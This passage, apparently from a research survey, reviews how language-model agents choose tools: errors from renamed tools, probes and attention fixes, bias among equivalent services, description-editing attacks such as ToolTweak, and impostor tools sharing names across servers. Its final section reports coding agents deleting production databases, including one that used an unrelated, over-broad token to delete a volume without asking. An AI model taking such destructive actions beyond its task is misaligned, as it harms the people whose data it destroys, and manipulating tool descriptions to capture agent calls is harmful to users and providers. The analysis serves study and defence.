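All five methods reduced wrong choices with the standard tools and increased them with new names, new descriptions or distractors. Gorilla had the largest effects on LLaMA-3.1-8B, reducing wrong choices from 22.8% to 13.2% with the standard tools but raising them from 50.4% to 58.9% with new names. Averaged over the six configurations, every method made both models worse, by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Qi and colleagues call this hallucination escape, because the errors move to other configurations instead of disappearing.

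Whether a method does more harm than good in practice depends on how often tools change. The average gives each configuration equal weight, but many companies use the same tools for months. If requests involved only the standard and renamed versions, Gorilla would still reduce LLaMA-3.1-8B's total errors as long as fewer than about 53% of requests involved a renamed tool.

The researchers attribute the side effect to a strengthening of the model's expectations. When they hid the tool list again after each fix, they found that prior strength had risen by 0.04 to 0.14, and methods that raised it more tended to do more damage relative to their benefit. The measurement leaves out the 7% to 24% of requests for which the model's favourite tool had changed. Those would include any cases where a fix weakened an expectation enough for another to replace it, so the true average increase may be smaller.

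LinSteer, a method for correcting which tool a model calls, can reinforce a tool's old name. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which averages a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool, then adds the difference between the two tools' averages to push the model from one tool to the other. Across eight models, this switched the call in 56% to 78% of tool pairs. In the final layer, however, the push affects only the first piece of text the model writes. If a developer calibrated the push while the right tool's name began with "currency", it would still favour that beginning after the tool was renamed `fx_historical_lookup`.

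Further training does not always have this side effect. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests with one fixed set of tool definitions, then tested it on 12 versions of the tools. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct calls, reduced success on several versions, by up to 26 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on the same requests did not reduce success on any version. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives similar examples. After a tool changed, a fine-tuned model tended to keep calling the old one, while a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes called the new one. Perhaps a model's habit of writing a certain name is strengthened more by imitating calls that contain it than by being rewarded for calls that work.

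The five methods did not include function masking, which Lin and colleagues designed to prevent this kind of habit. An obvious next step would be to test a model trained with function masking on the six configurations.

### Reading the conflict before the call

Before a model writes a call, its activations may show that the tool list conflicts with the name it expects. Qi and colleagues tested this by training probes, small classifiers that read the activations after the model has processed the request and the list, to distinguish matching lists from conflicting ones. On new requests, the best probe was correct 87.2% of the time for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 85.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B. Both probes read a layer somewhat past the middle of the network.

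A model can detect an unexpected name and still choose correctly, so the researchers tested whether the probe's score predicted wrong choices among the conflicting cases alone. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong choice gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 0.84 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.81 for Qwen-3.5-9B. LLaMA-3.1-8B chose wrongly in 19.6% of the fifth of cases with the lowest scores, compared with 81.2% of the fifth with the highest.

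This is useful for a warning but not reliable enough to block calls automatically, because nearly a fifth of the cases in the lowest group were wrong and nearly a fifth of those in the highest group were right.

#### What the probe may be detecting

A probe could score well by detecting unusual names rather than a conflict. To test this, the researchers gave a tool a new name that still fitted the model's expectation. If the model expected `fetch_weather_info`, for example, the tool became `retrieve_weather_data`, while the conflicting version was `geo_obs_historical`. On a scale from 0 to 1, LLaMA-3.1-8B's average conflict score was 0.24 for expected names, 0.41 for similar new names and 0.81 for conflicting ones. Novelty therefore explains less than half of the rise in the score.

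The comparison doesn't rule out that the probe may be detecting a poor match between the tool's name and the request, regardless of what the model expected. `retrieve_weather_data` shares the word "weather" with a request about the weather, and `geo_obs_historical` doesn't. Detecting a poor match would still be a useful warning, but it would be weaker evidence that the tool list conflicts with the model's expectation.

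Prior strength may also serve as a warning, and measuring it does not require access to activations. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the error rate rose from 18.3% to 79.0% across groups sorted by prior strength, almost the same range as when they were sorted by probe score. A developer who can only send text to a model could hide the tool list, sample ten answers, and check whether the most common name appears in the real list. This would require ten extra answers per request, and Qi and colleagues did not test it as a warning system.

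### EscapeGuard

The researchers then used the probe to correct the model while it ran. Their method, EscapeGuard, increases the attention the model pays to the names and descriptions of the listed tools, but only when the conflict score is above 0.6. Attention determines how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next one. Once the model has named a tool, EscapeGuard can also increase attention to that tool's parameters.

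EscapeGuard adds a bonus to the attention score of each relevant piece of text:

bonus = 1.8 · (P − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)

If the conflict score P is 0.8, the bonus is 0.9. Attention scores are exponents, so the bonus multiplies the weight of the tool text by e^0.9, or about 2.5, before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

When tools had new names, the method reduced wrong choices from 50.4% to 8.6% in LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 47.6% to 6.8% in Qwen-3.5-9B. With the standard tools, it reduced them to 7.4% and 5.6%. It added 4% to 6% to the running time. It helped least with distractors, where LLaMA-3.1-8B still chose wrongly 24.4% of the time, probably because the misleading tools received extra attention too.

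Experiments that removed parts of EscapeGuard suggest that the extra attention matters more than the probe. On four ordinary benchmarks, the two models chose wrongly in about 19% of cases without EscapeGuard and 8.3% with it. When the researchers applied the extra attention to every request, regardless of the conflict score, the rate was 11.2%. Extra attention to random parts of the input also reduced the rate, to 14.8%, so not all of the improvement comes from attention to the tool list.

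The comparison with the five earlier methods also favours EscapeGuard, because its probe was trained on tools with changed names and descriptions, while the other methods were trained only on the standard versions. The test requests were new, but the probe had already been trained on the same kind of change. A fairer comparison would also train the earlier methods on renamed tools.

EscapeGuard requires access to read and change the model's activations. Developers can do this with their own models, and anyone can do it with open-weight models, but customers who use a model through a web service cannot. Each new model version also needs new probes, which take 15 to 25 minutes to train for the models in the study.

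### Larger and newer models

Qi and colleagues ran most of their tests on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but they also tried renamed tools on larger ones. Renaming raised the rate of wrong choices from 12.4% to 36.8% in LLaMA-3.1-70B and from 10.8% to 34.4% in Qwen-3.5-27B. The larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but renaming still added about 24 percentage points to their error rates, compared with 28 in the smaller models.

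Liu and colleagues found that renaming tools had almost no effect in two of the same models. They replaced tool names with meaningless labels such as `fn_1748c5` and kept the descriptions. The success rate of the older Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54% to 27%. In the eight other open models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the rate changed by at most three percentage points.

The results may conflict because Qi and colleagues renamed only the correct tool, leaving the others with familiar names that could attract the model, while Liu and colleagues renamed every tool. If losing a helpful name were the main problem, meaningless labels should have done at least as much damage as `fx_historical_lookup`. This suggests that the familiar names of the wrong tools caused much of the harm. But Liu and colleagues also let the agent try again after calling a tool that didn't exist, which would have corrected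 one kind of mistake that Qi and colleagues counted. Renaming one tool and then all of them, with the same requests and scoring, would test this explanation.

There are few results for leading commercial models. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The changed names ranged from readable alternatives to codes that looked like internal labels. Average success fell from 97.9% without changes to 93.0% with changed names, a much smaller loss than in Qi and colleagues' study. In a separate test with altered tool names and descriptions, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 21 of 30 tasks. When the researchers added explicit aliases next to the altered names, it succeeded on all 30. Its earlier failures apparently came more from missing information than from persisting with an expected name.

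All seven models have newer successors. Liu and colleagues tested two more recent commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, but not with meaningless labels. Both did worse when each tool's name began with its category, as in `climate_set_thermostat`, but in that version they also had to choose from all 168 tools at once. The long list is the more likely cause, because an open model that the researchers tested with the same list scored almost the same with and without the prefixes. Nobody seems to have published a test of the strongest models of late 2026 in which only the correct tool has a new name.

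### Never showing the model the real names

Function masking hides names during training, but the model sees the real ones when it is in use. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) hides them in both stages. A small program turns `forecast(city, date)` into `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)` before the model sees the list, then translates the model's call back for the real software. The model therefore has to rely on information other than the names.

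The model could still learn to prefer a position in the list or a particular number. Each training request therefore comes with a second list, in which the tools have new numbers and a new order. This list also contains an inferior copy of each tool, for example one described as slower or outdated, or one with an unsuitable parameter. The training penalizes the model if its probabilities for equivalent tools differ between the two lists. On function-calling tests with kinds of changes not seen in training, an ordinarily trained agent lost nearly 25% in accuracy, and the new method recovered 10.5% without reducing accuracy on the original tools. The models in these tests had only 3 and 4 billion parameters.

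Hiding tool names works only if the descriptions are good enough to replace them. *Live API-Bench* (2025) gave agents tools named only "func" and a number, without training the agents for such names. Performance dropped slightly on one of its three data sets and severely on the other two. A developer whose tool descriptions are short or vague would therefore need to improve them before hiding the names.

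## Choosing between competing tools by their names and descriptions

In the currency example, only one tool could answer the request, so an agent that chose another because its name was familiar made a mistake. Other lists contain several tools that do the same job. A marketplace may offer five weather services that can all return tomorrow's forecast for Paris. The agent has to pick one, and usually it knows only what the providers have written about their services.

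### Five services for the same job

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly models spread their calls across such services. They sorted real services from the RapidAPI marketplace into ten groups of five, for tasks such as forecasting the weather, identifying a text's language and turning addresses into coordinates. Each group had 100 requests that all five services could answer. Seven models received each request five times, with the list rotated so that every service appeared once in each position.

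To measure bias, the researchers compared each service's share of the calls with an equal share:

δ = ½ · Σ |P_i − 1/K|

Here P_i is the share of calls that went to service i, and K is the number of services. If one service gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, δ is ½ · (0.4 + 4 · 0.1) = 0.4, meaning 40% of the calls would have to move to other services to make the shares equal. The researchers used the same formula for positions in the list and averaged the two results to get a combined score.

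| Model | Bias towards services | Bias towards positions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

Blankenstein and colleagues take combined scores of 0.3 to 0.4 to mean that roughly 30% to 40% of the choices would have to change, but this understates the bias. A model that called the same service every time would score 0.8 for services and 0 for positions, because that service appears equally often in every position. A model that always called the first service on the list would score the reverse. Both would have a combined score of only 0.4, and the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp are close to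 that.

Position mattered most in groups where no service stood out. In the other groups, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the large Qwen3 model had similar favourites. In the group for addresses and coordinates, some services received ten times as many calls as others.

#### Names, descriptions and parameters

To find out what Gemini and GPT-3.5-turbo were responding to, the researchers changed one part of the listings at a time and measured how many calls moved to a different service. Descriptions mattered most for both models. Replacing every description, including those of the parameters, with random text moved about 45% of Gemini's calls. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved 34%. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects, and changing only the parameter descriptions had the smallest.

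The exchange of descriptions is the fairest of these tests because both descriptions were readable and described the same job, whereas an agent has good reason to avoid a service whose description is gibberish. The results varied between groups. In one, the two services swapped popularity along with their descriptions, while in another almost nothing changed.

Names had only a small effect on the choice between competing tools, while Qi and colleagues found that renaming a single tool was harmful. These findings may be compatible, because five competing providers cannot all use the name that a model expects, and an agent can switch from one to another without making a mistake. The two studies also tested different models, so they don't settle how much names matter in general.

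Blankenstein and colleagues have thin statistical evidence for their claim that the similarity between a request and a service's description is the strongest driver of selection. They tried to predict each service's share of calls from seven features, including this similarity, the number of parameters and the age of the service. For GPT-4.1 mini, the features together explained 14% of the variation, about what seven sets of random numbers would be expected to explain with only 50 services. The features explained the most variation for ToolLLaMA, at 39%, but for that model a closer match between the request and one of the two descriptions they measured was associated with fewer calls. Their experiments with changed descriptions are better evidence that descriptions matter, though they don't show that similarity is the reason.

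#### Repeated exposure in training

A model may also favour a service because that service appeared more often in its training text. To test this, the researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. That service's share of the model's calls to language-identification services rose from 0.6% before this training to 12.2% after a third of it, and was 12.8% at the end.

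This is a twentyfold increase, but the service still fell below the 20% that an equal split would give it. Exposure can shift a model's choices without making it choose that service most often. The training texts repeated both the service's name and its description, so the experiment can't show which of these the model had learned to prefer. It also covered only one service, which was unpopular.

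#### Picking at random

The proposed remedy separates two decisions that a model normally makes at once. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, first lists the services that can handle the request. Ordinary software then picks one at random. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias fell from 0.380 to 0.094.

The researchers tested the filter separately on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate services, of which two to five were suitable. Over 99% of the services it let through were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two were suitable. If it tends to miss the same services each time, the random choice that follows can't correct the disadvantage to their providers. The filter also relies on the providers' own descriptions, so it would let through a service that falsely claims to do the job.

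### How far wording can move a choice

The providers in *BiasBusters* wrote their descriptions independently of the experiment. Other researchers have tested the effect of editing a description to attract more calls.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that were identical except for the description. The most effective edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. On average across ten models, the edited tool was used from almost equally often to about 11 times as often as the original, depending on the kind of edit. Some edits that worked on GPT-4.1 had hardly any effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

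These shifts would not appear in an ordinary test of accuracy. Both tools did the same thing, so GPT-4.1 made a correct call for about 80% of the requests whether or not one description had been edited.

Position had a strong effect here too. With two identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool for 80.2% of requests and the second for 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. The researchers therefore tested every edit in both orders. But the tools' names also ended in 1 and 2, so part of the apparent preference for the first position may have been a preference for the number 1. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolTweak* that such a number alone could drastically change how often a model picked one of two identical tools.

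*ToolTweak* is an automated attack that revises a tool's name and description. Sneh and colleagues tested it on ten groups of five equivalent services, like those in *BiasBusters*. They also tested a defence in which the model rewrites all descriptions in neutral language before it chooses a tool. The table shows how often the models called the targeted tool, averaged over all the tools in the groups.

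| Model | Original listing | After the attack | After the attack, with neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19% | 74% | 63% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20% | 34% | 27% |

Each of the five tools in a group took its turn as the target, so the average before the attack had to be close to 20%, even if one tool received nearly all the calls. The figures after the attack slightly overstate its effect because they come from the best of several versions.

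Rewriting the tool descriptions in neutral language made every model less likely to choose the targeted tool, but that tool kept an advantage. The defence left the names unchanged, so some of the remaining advantage may have come from them. When the attack could adapt to the defence, it recovered some of its effect, and the rate at which DeepSeek chose the targeted tool rose from 49% to 60%. The researchers also tried to filter out manipulated descriptions by measuring how predictable their wording was, but manipulated and ordinary descriptions had almost completely overlapping scores. Neither defence offers a guarantee, but separate work aims to provide statistical guarantees for tool selection.

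#### Ordinary praise

Providers can gain calls with ordinary sales language, without an automated attack. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested such language on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, offering two tools for one request in each trial. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Combining several kinds of praise, none of which made a checkable claim, raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. On new types of task that Wang held back until the end, the gains were 35 and 31 points.

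A single technical specification raised a tool's share about as much as the most effective single phrase of praise, even though a specification can be checked. Position had a larger effect than either, and when the two listings were identical, both models chose the first one about 86% of the time.

In an earlier, more exploratory experiment, Wang found that five models from three developers all favoured sales-heavy descriptions, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so least. It also chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time, so a provider can't assume that the top of the list is the best place.

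A "Sponsored" label reduced the advantage of the sales-heavy tool by 26 to 34 points in four of these models but barely affected DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude, where it reduced the advantage by 12 points.

### Sticking with an earlier choice

In all of these tests, the model chose only once. In a longer conversation, its earlier calls can influence later ones. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that models tend to reuse a tool they have already called, even after unrelated exchanges with the user, and sometimes for a request the tool does not fit.

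Reusing the same tool is often sensible. A user who compares the weather in Paris and Rome is better off with two forecasts from the same service, and a tool that has just worked will probably work again. Reuse becomes a mistake when the request or the tool has changed. If an agent picked a weather service for a poor reason in its first call, reuse also gives that choice more influence than in a single-turn test.

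*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) examines the second kind of change. During a session, one group of tools stops being reliable and another becomes reliable. The test measures whether the agent switches. The researchers tried a prompt to make agents adapt, but it did not work on every model.

In the long tasks of *PlanBench-XL* (2026), however, agents search for new tools as they go, and they too often chose the ones they had found recently. In about 44% of the cases where a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier. The two results are compatible, because an agent may keep using tools it has already called, as in the first result, but lose track of tools it has only seen in a list, as in the second.

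### Two tools with the same name

So far, who provides the tool has made little difference to the user. But a company that asks an agent to fetch a confidential dataset wants the agent to use the company's own tool, even if an outsider's tool works equally well.

The Model Context Protocol requires tool names to be unique within a server but not between servers, so an agent connected to two servers can receive two tools with the same name. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested what happens when one of these tools is an impostor. They call it "tool-provider misbinding" when an agent sends the impostor a request meant for the legitimate provider. The attacker in their experiment controlled only the listing of its own tool.

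The legitimate tool was called `data_fetch_and_store`, and it fetched a dataset and saved it at a chosen destination. The researchers varied three features of the impostor:

- Its name was either the same or unrelated to the task.
- Its description was unrelated, an exact copy, or a version of the original with added claims of official approval.
- Its parameters either fitted the task or did not.

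This 2 × 3 × 2 design gives 12 versions of the impostor. Each of five models ran 50 times on each version, five times for each of ten differently worded requests. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model called the impostor. The clarification rate is the share in which it asked the user or declined to decide. In all other runs, it called the legitimate tool. The table averages the rates over the five models.

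| Impostor's name | Impostor's description | Violations, unsuitable parameters | Clarifications, unsuitable parameters | Violations, suitable parameters | Clarifications, suitable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated | Copied | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Unrelated | Claims of approval | 0% | 0% | 23% | 16% |
| Same | Unrelated | 0.4% | 4% | 28% | 9% |
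| Same | Copied | 0% | 14% | 78% | 22% |
| Same | Claims of approval | 16% | 15% | 78% | 21% |

The cues worked mainly in combination. An impostor that shared only the name received one call in 250 runs, and impostors with only a copied description or only suitable parameters received none. An impostor with all three received 78% of the calls.

Suitable parameters made the largest difference, raising the violation rate from zero to 78% among impostors with the same name and a copied description. The models were right to consider parameters, because a tool that cannot accept a dataset's name cannot fetch the dataset. But suitable parameters show only that a tool could do the job, not whose tool it is.

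#### The exact copy

When the impostor had the same name, a copied description and suitable parameters, no model called the legitimate tool. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 called the impostor every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it in 84% of runs and asked for clarification in the other 16%. Claude Sonnet 5 asked for clarification in 94% of runs and called the impostor in 6%.

The impostor's 78% success rate is surprising, because its name and description were the same as the legitimate tool's, and a model that picked at random would have called each about half the time. Something other than the name and description must have determined the choice, perhaps the order of the tools, a small difference in their parameters, or the way the software handled two tools with one name. A preference for tools in a certain position could produce this result, and Anbiaee and colleagues do not report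 varying the order. In another order, the same models might have called the legitimate tool every time without being any better at recognising it, so the 78% is a poor estimate of how often a copied listing would succeed elsewhere.

The versions with unrelated names are more informative, since those impostors had to compete with a tool whose name fitted the task. An impostor with an unrelated name but suitable parameters and claims of approval attracted 42% of Gemini's calls and 50% of DeepSeek's. Claude never called it but asked for clarification in 22% of runs. The choice of unrelated name also seems to have made a difference. When the researchers repeated the test with five different names, all unrelated to the task, GPT-5.4's violation rate averaged 25%, compared with 4% in the main experiment, and was zero with one of the names.

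Adding more impostors had mixed effects. When the impostors had the same name, an unrelated description and suitable parameters, increasing their number from one to ten raised Qwen's violation rate from 40% to 100% but lowered DeepSeek's from 28% to zero. Claude mostly responded by asking for clarification more often. The study used only one task, so the rates could be quite different for tools that send mail or make payments.

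### What a verified provider settles

If two listings contain the same text, no model, however capable, can tell from the text which one is legitimate. Adding the provider's name to the description doesn't help, because an impostor can copy that too.

The software around the model can identify a tool's source more reliably. It opened the connection to each server, so it can match each listing to the server that sent it, and it can verify that server's identity cryptographically. Anbiaee and colleagues propose making the verified provider part of the tool's identity. The client software would then treat `data_fetch_and_store` from the company's server and `data_fetch_and_store` from a stranger's server as two different tools.

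An administrator might approve the company's server as the only source of tools for fetching datasets. When a new listing arrives, the client checks a digital signature to confirm where it came from. If the stranger's server offers a tool for the same purpose, the client leaves that tool out of the list or refuses to run it. The model still decides whether to fetch a dataset and which one, but it no longer has to choose between providers.

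This would also make Claude Sonnet 5's cautious behaviour more useful. Asking the user which of two tools to call helps little if the user sees the same identical listings as the model. If the client shows the verified provider next to each tool, the user can give an informed answer.

Anbiaee and colleagues showed the problem in their experiment, but they did not test a client that works this way, so the argument for the remedy rests on logic. Verification can establish that a listing comes from a certain company, but not that the company is honest or its tool is good. Somebody still has to decide which providers to trust with which tasks, though for a weather forecast the user may be happy with any of them.

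### When the choice becomes a fault

Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favouring a service for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, and they treat an equal split as the unbiased ideal. This standard is odd for a single user, because if five services are equally good, calling the same one every time does no harm and may make results more consistent. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) likewise describes its subject as a choice in which no candidate is wrong.

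The services in *BiasBusters* may not have been equally good, either. The researchers grouped them by their listed functions, without comparing their speed, accuracy or price. The models couldn't compare these either, so choosing the clearest description is a reasonable way to break a tie.

Choosing a tool by its wording is no longer reasonable when the wording outweighs a fact in the listing that should decide the choice. Wang tested this with GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini by praising a tool that could not do the job. If the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, with or without praise. If the problem was a numerical limit, praise raised the share of trials in which the model chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51% for nano and from zero to 21% for mini.

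The errors were most common when the comparison took some effort. One request involved a 300 MB file, and the tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. GPT-5.4 nano chose the 5 MB tool in half of the trials without praise and in 80% of those with it. When an email had to go to 120 people and one tool allowed only three recipients, the model never chose that tool without praise, but chose it in 20% of trials with praise.

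The right answer is the same in both versions of each paired test, so the tests show real harm from wording that carries no information. However, praise made the descriptions longer in this part of the study, so length may have contributed. Wang also separated the numerical limits from the other kinds only after seeing the data.

GPT-5.4 nano chose the adequate tool more often when the listings gave the tools' limits in separate fields instead of sentences. When the listings included praise, the fields raised the rate from 49% to 75% of trials. Without praise, they raised it only from 84% to 88%, so the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of the praise.

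A tool can also be a poor choice because it has more access than the task requires. For example, an agent that only has to read a file should not use a tool that can delete the whole folder. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) measured how often agents chose such tools. By its strict measure, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B. Adding each tool's privilege level and cost to its description lowered the rate by 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B and by 3.3 for GPT-5.2. The new wording improved the agents' choices because it gave them relevant information.

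#### Harm to other providers

Choices that are each harmless to the user can together be unfair to providers. Many services charge per request, so one that receives ten times as many calls as an equivalent rival earns roughly ten times as much. Several leading models have similar preferences, so a provider that loses calls from one model will probably lose them from others too. It is hard to say how much money is at stake. Blankenstein and colleagues estimate that RapidAPI's developers earn at least $270,000 a month from all requests, but nobody knows what share comes from agents.

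The effect of wording also gives providers a reason to exaggerate. Wang models this with a factor κ, by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen. If two equal providers compete and only one uses praise, its share of the calls rises from one half to

κ / (κ + 1)

For GPT-5.4 nano, κ was about 23, so a provider that alone uses praise gets 96% of the calls. Its rival gets only 4%, but can return to 50% by using praise too. Praise therefore gains a provider 46% of all calls whether or not its rival uses it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both providers have a reason to use praise, but once both do, they are back at equal shares and have paid for the extra text.

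If a marketplace removed praise from the listings and shuffled their order, providers would gain much less from such wording. Choosing at random among suitable tools would have a similar effect, but a slow, expensive service would then get as many calls as a fast, cheap one. To avoid this, a marketplace could measure speed, price and reliability itself and show agents the results in separate fields. Wang recommends fields that the marketplace controls and notes that the marketplace would have to verify their contents, but did not test this verification.

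## Real failures: deleted data and invented software packages

In 2026, three developers reported that coding agents had destroyed their data. In each account, a word such as "staging", "shadow" or "mirror" appears close to the damage, but the word may not have influenced the agent's choice. Testing that would require running the same task twice and changing only the name, and a real failure provides at most one of those two runs.

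### What an investigator would need

To attribute an incident to a name, an investigator would need a log showing that the agent read the name before it acted, and that a fact contradicting the name was in its input or easy to look up. The investigator would then have to restore the session to the moment before the mistake and run a renaming test from there, which is harder. If the deletion becomes much rarer under the new name, the original name contributed to the mistake.

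Nobody seems to have published a replay or a full log for any of the three cases, so outsiders can only ask whether a name could have contributed and whether the other circumstances would explain the action on their own.

All three agents admitted fault in writing, but these admissions are weak evidence of what caused the failures. A model writes an apology as it writes any text, by continuing what came before, which by then includes the damage and sometimes an angry owner's question. The model has access to the commands it ran, and an investigator could check a statement like "I didn't read the documentation" against the log. The model's account of why it preferred one command to another is much harder to check, because the reasons a model gives do not always match what influenced it.

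### PocketOS and the staging volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database, which held its customers' records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

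The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes should do no harm. It found a mismatched credential and, without asking, tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files. The deletion required an access token, a string that works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other operation on the company's account at Railway, which hosted the system. The agent erased the data in nine seconds with a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway.

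*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's statement by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the request, the token and the token's account-wide access. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those deletions too.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about some of the other details. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab lists several kinds with narrower permissions, though he concedes that the token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, leaving him with a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made them look unavailable. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Crane announced on April 27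 that Railway had recovered the data. Both parties confirmed this publicly, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

The word "staging" may have mattered. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting "a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. If this account is accurate, looking up where the volume was used would have corrected the guess.

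But the explanation fits at least two mistakes. The agent may have seen a volume labelled as staging and trusted the label, in which case the name could have driven its choice. Or it may have assumed that anything it came across while working in staging belonged to staging, which wouldn't require a misleading label. The request doesn't show which mistake occurred, because it identifies the volume only by a string that begins `3d2c42fb`. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports what label, if any, the agent had seen next to that string.

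The rest of the confession is a reason not to rely on its wording. The agent claimed to have violated every principle it had been given, and quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that records a project's history. But the agent deleted the volume through a web request, not a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover the deletion. The agent may have confessed so thoroughly simply because of how the question was asked.

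Abdelwahab's diagnosis is nearly the opposite of the agent's. He writes that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things, and that an agent often doesn't. On his account, the distinction had too little influence on the agent, whereas the agent's own account was that the word "staging" had too much. Replaying the task with the environment renamed `env_2` would help to show which is right. Either way, the word could explain only why the agent treated the deletion as safe, not why it deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, or why a token for managing web domains could erase a database.

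### A live database in the place of a disposable one

In late July a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a personal website's database within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to July 28 and reproduces the opening of the post. Most of the detail comes from Alexander Antipov's article for the Russian site SecurityLab, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), whose title quotes the agent's admission. Later retellings are less reliable, and one in the incident database places the event in early August, several days after Antipov's article appeared.

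The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. For this job, Claude had a direct connection to the live database, hosted by Supabase. It also had permission to study the code, run commands, and repair the database's structure and content on its own.

The damage came from `prisma migrate diff`, a command in Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. The command compares two versions of that structure. Prisma keeps a folder of migrations, which are step-by-step instructions for building the tables. To find out what the migrations produce, Prisma can replay them in a disposable "shadow database", which it empties first. The agent supplied the address of the live database in the parameter `--shadow-database-url`, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated migrations folder.

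The reset affected all 22 tables and removed users, reviews, almost 130 entries about tools and the settings for 21 comparison pages. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them. The developer could restore most of the content from backups and other sources.

According to Antipov's headline, Claude confused the live environment with a test one. The command is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. The agent may have known that the address pointed to the live database but not that Prisma empties any database passed in that parameter. Or it may have needed an address to make the command run and used the one it had.

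If a name misled the agent, it was most likely `diff`. In most software a diff compares two things and prints the differences without changing either, so an agent that relied on this association might have thought the command was safe to run anywhere. The parameter's name, however, was a fairly good warning, because "shadow database" is Prisma's term for the disposable copy. An agent that gave this name more weight would have been less likely to enter the address of a live database. The published accounts don't show whether the agent trusted `diff` too much, paid too little attention to "shadow database", or was affected by neither name.

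Knowing either that Prisma empties the shadow database or that the address in the command belonged to the live site would have prevented the loss. The permissions explain the scale of the damage better than any name does, because the same command could not have emptied the live database with a read-only login.

### Links that led out of the test folder

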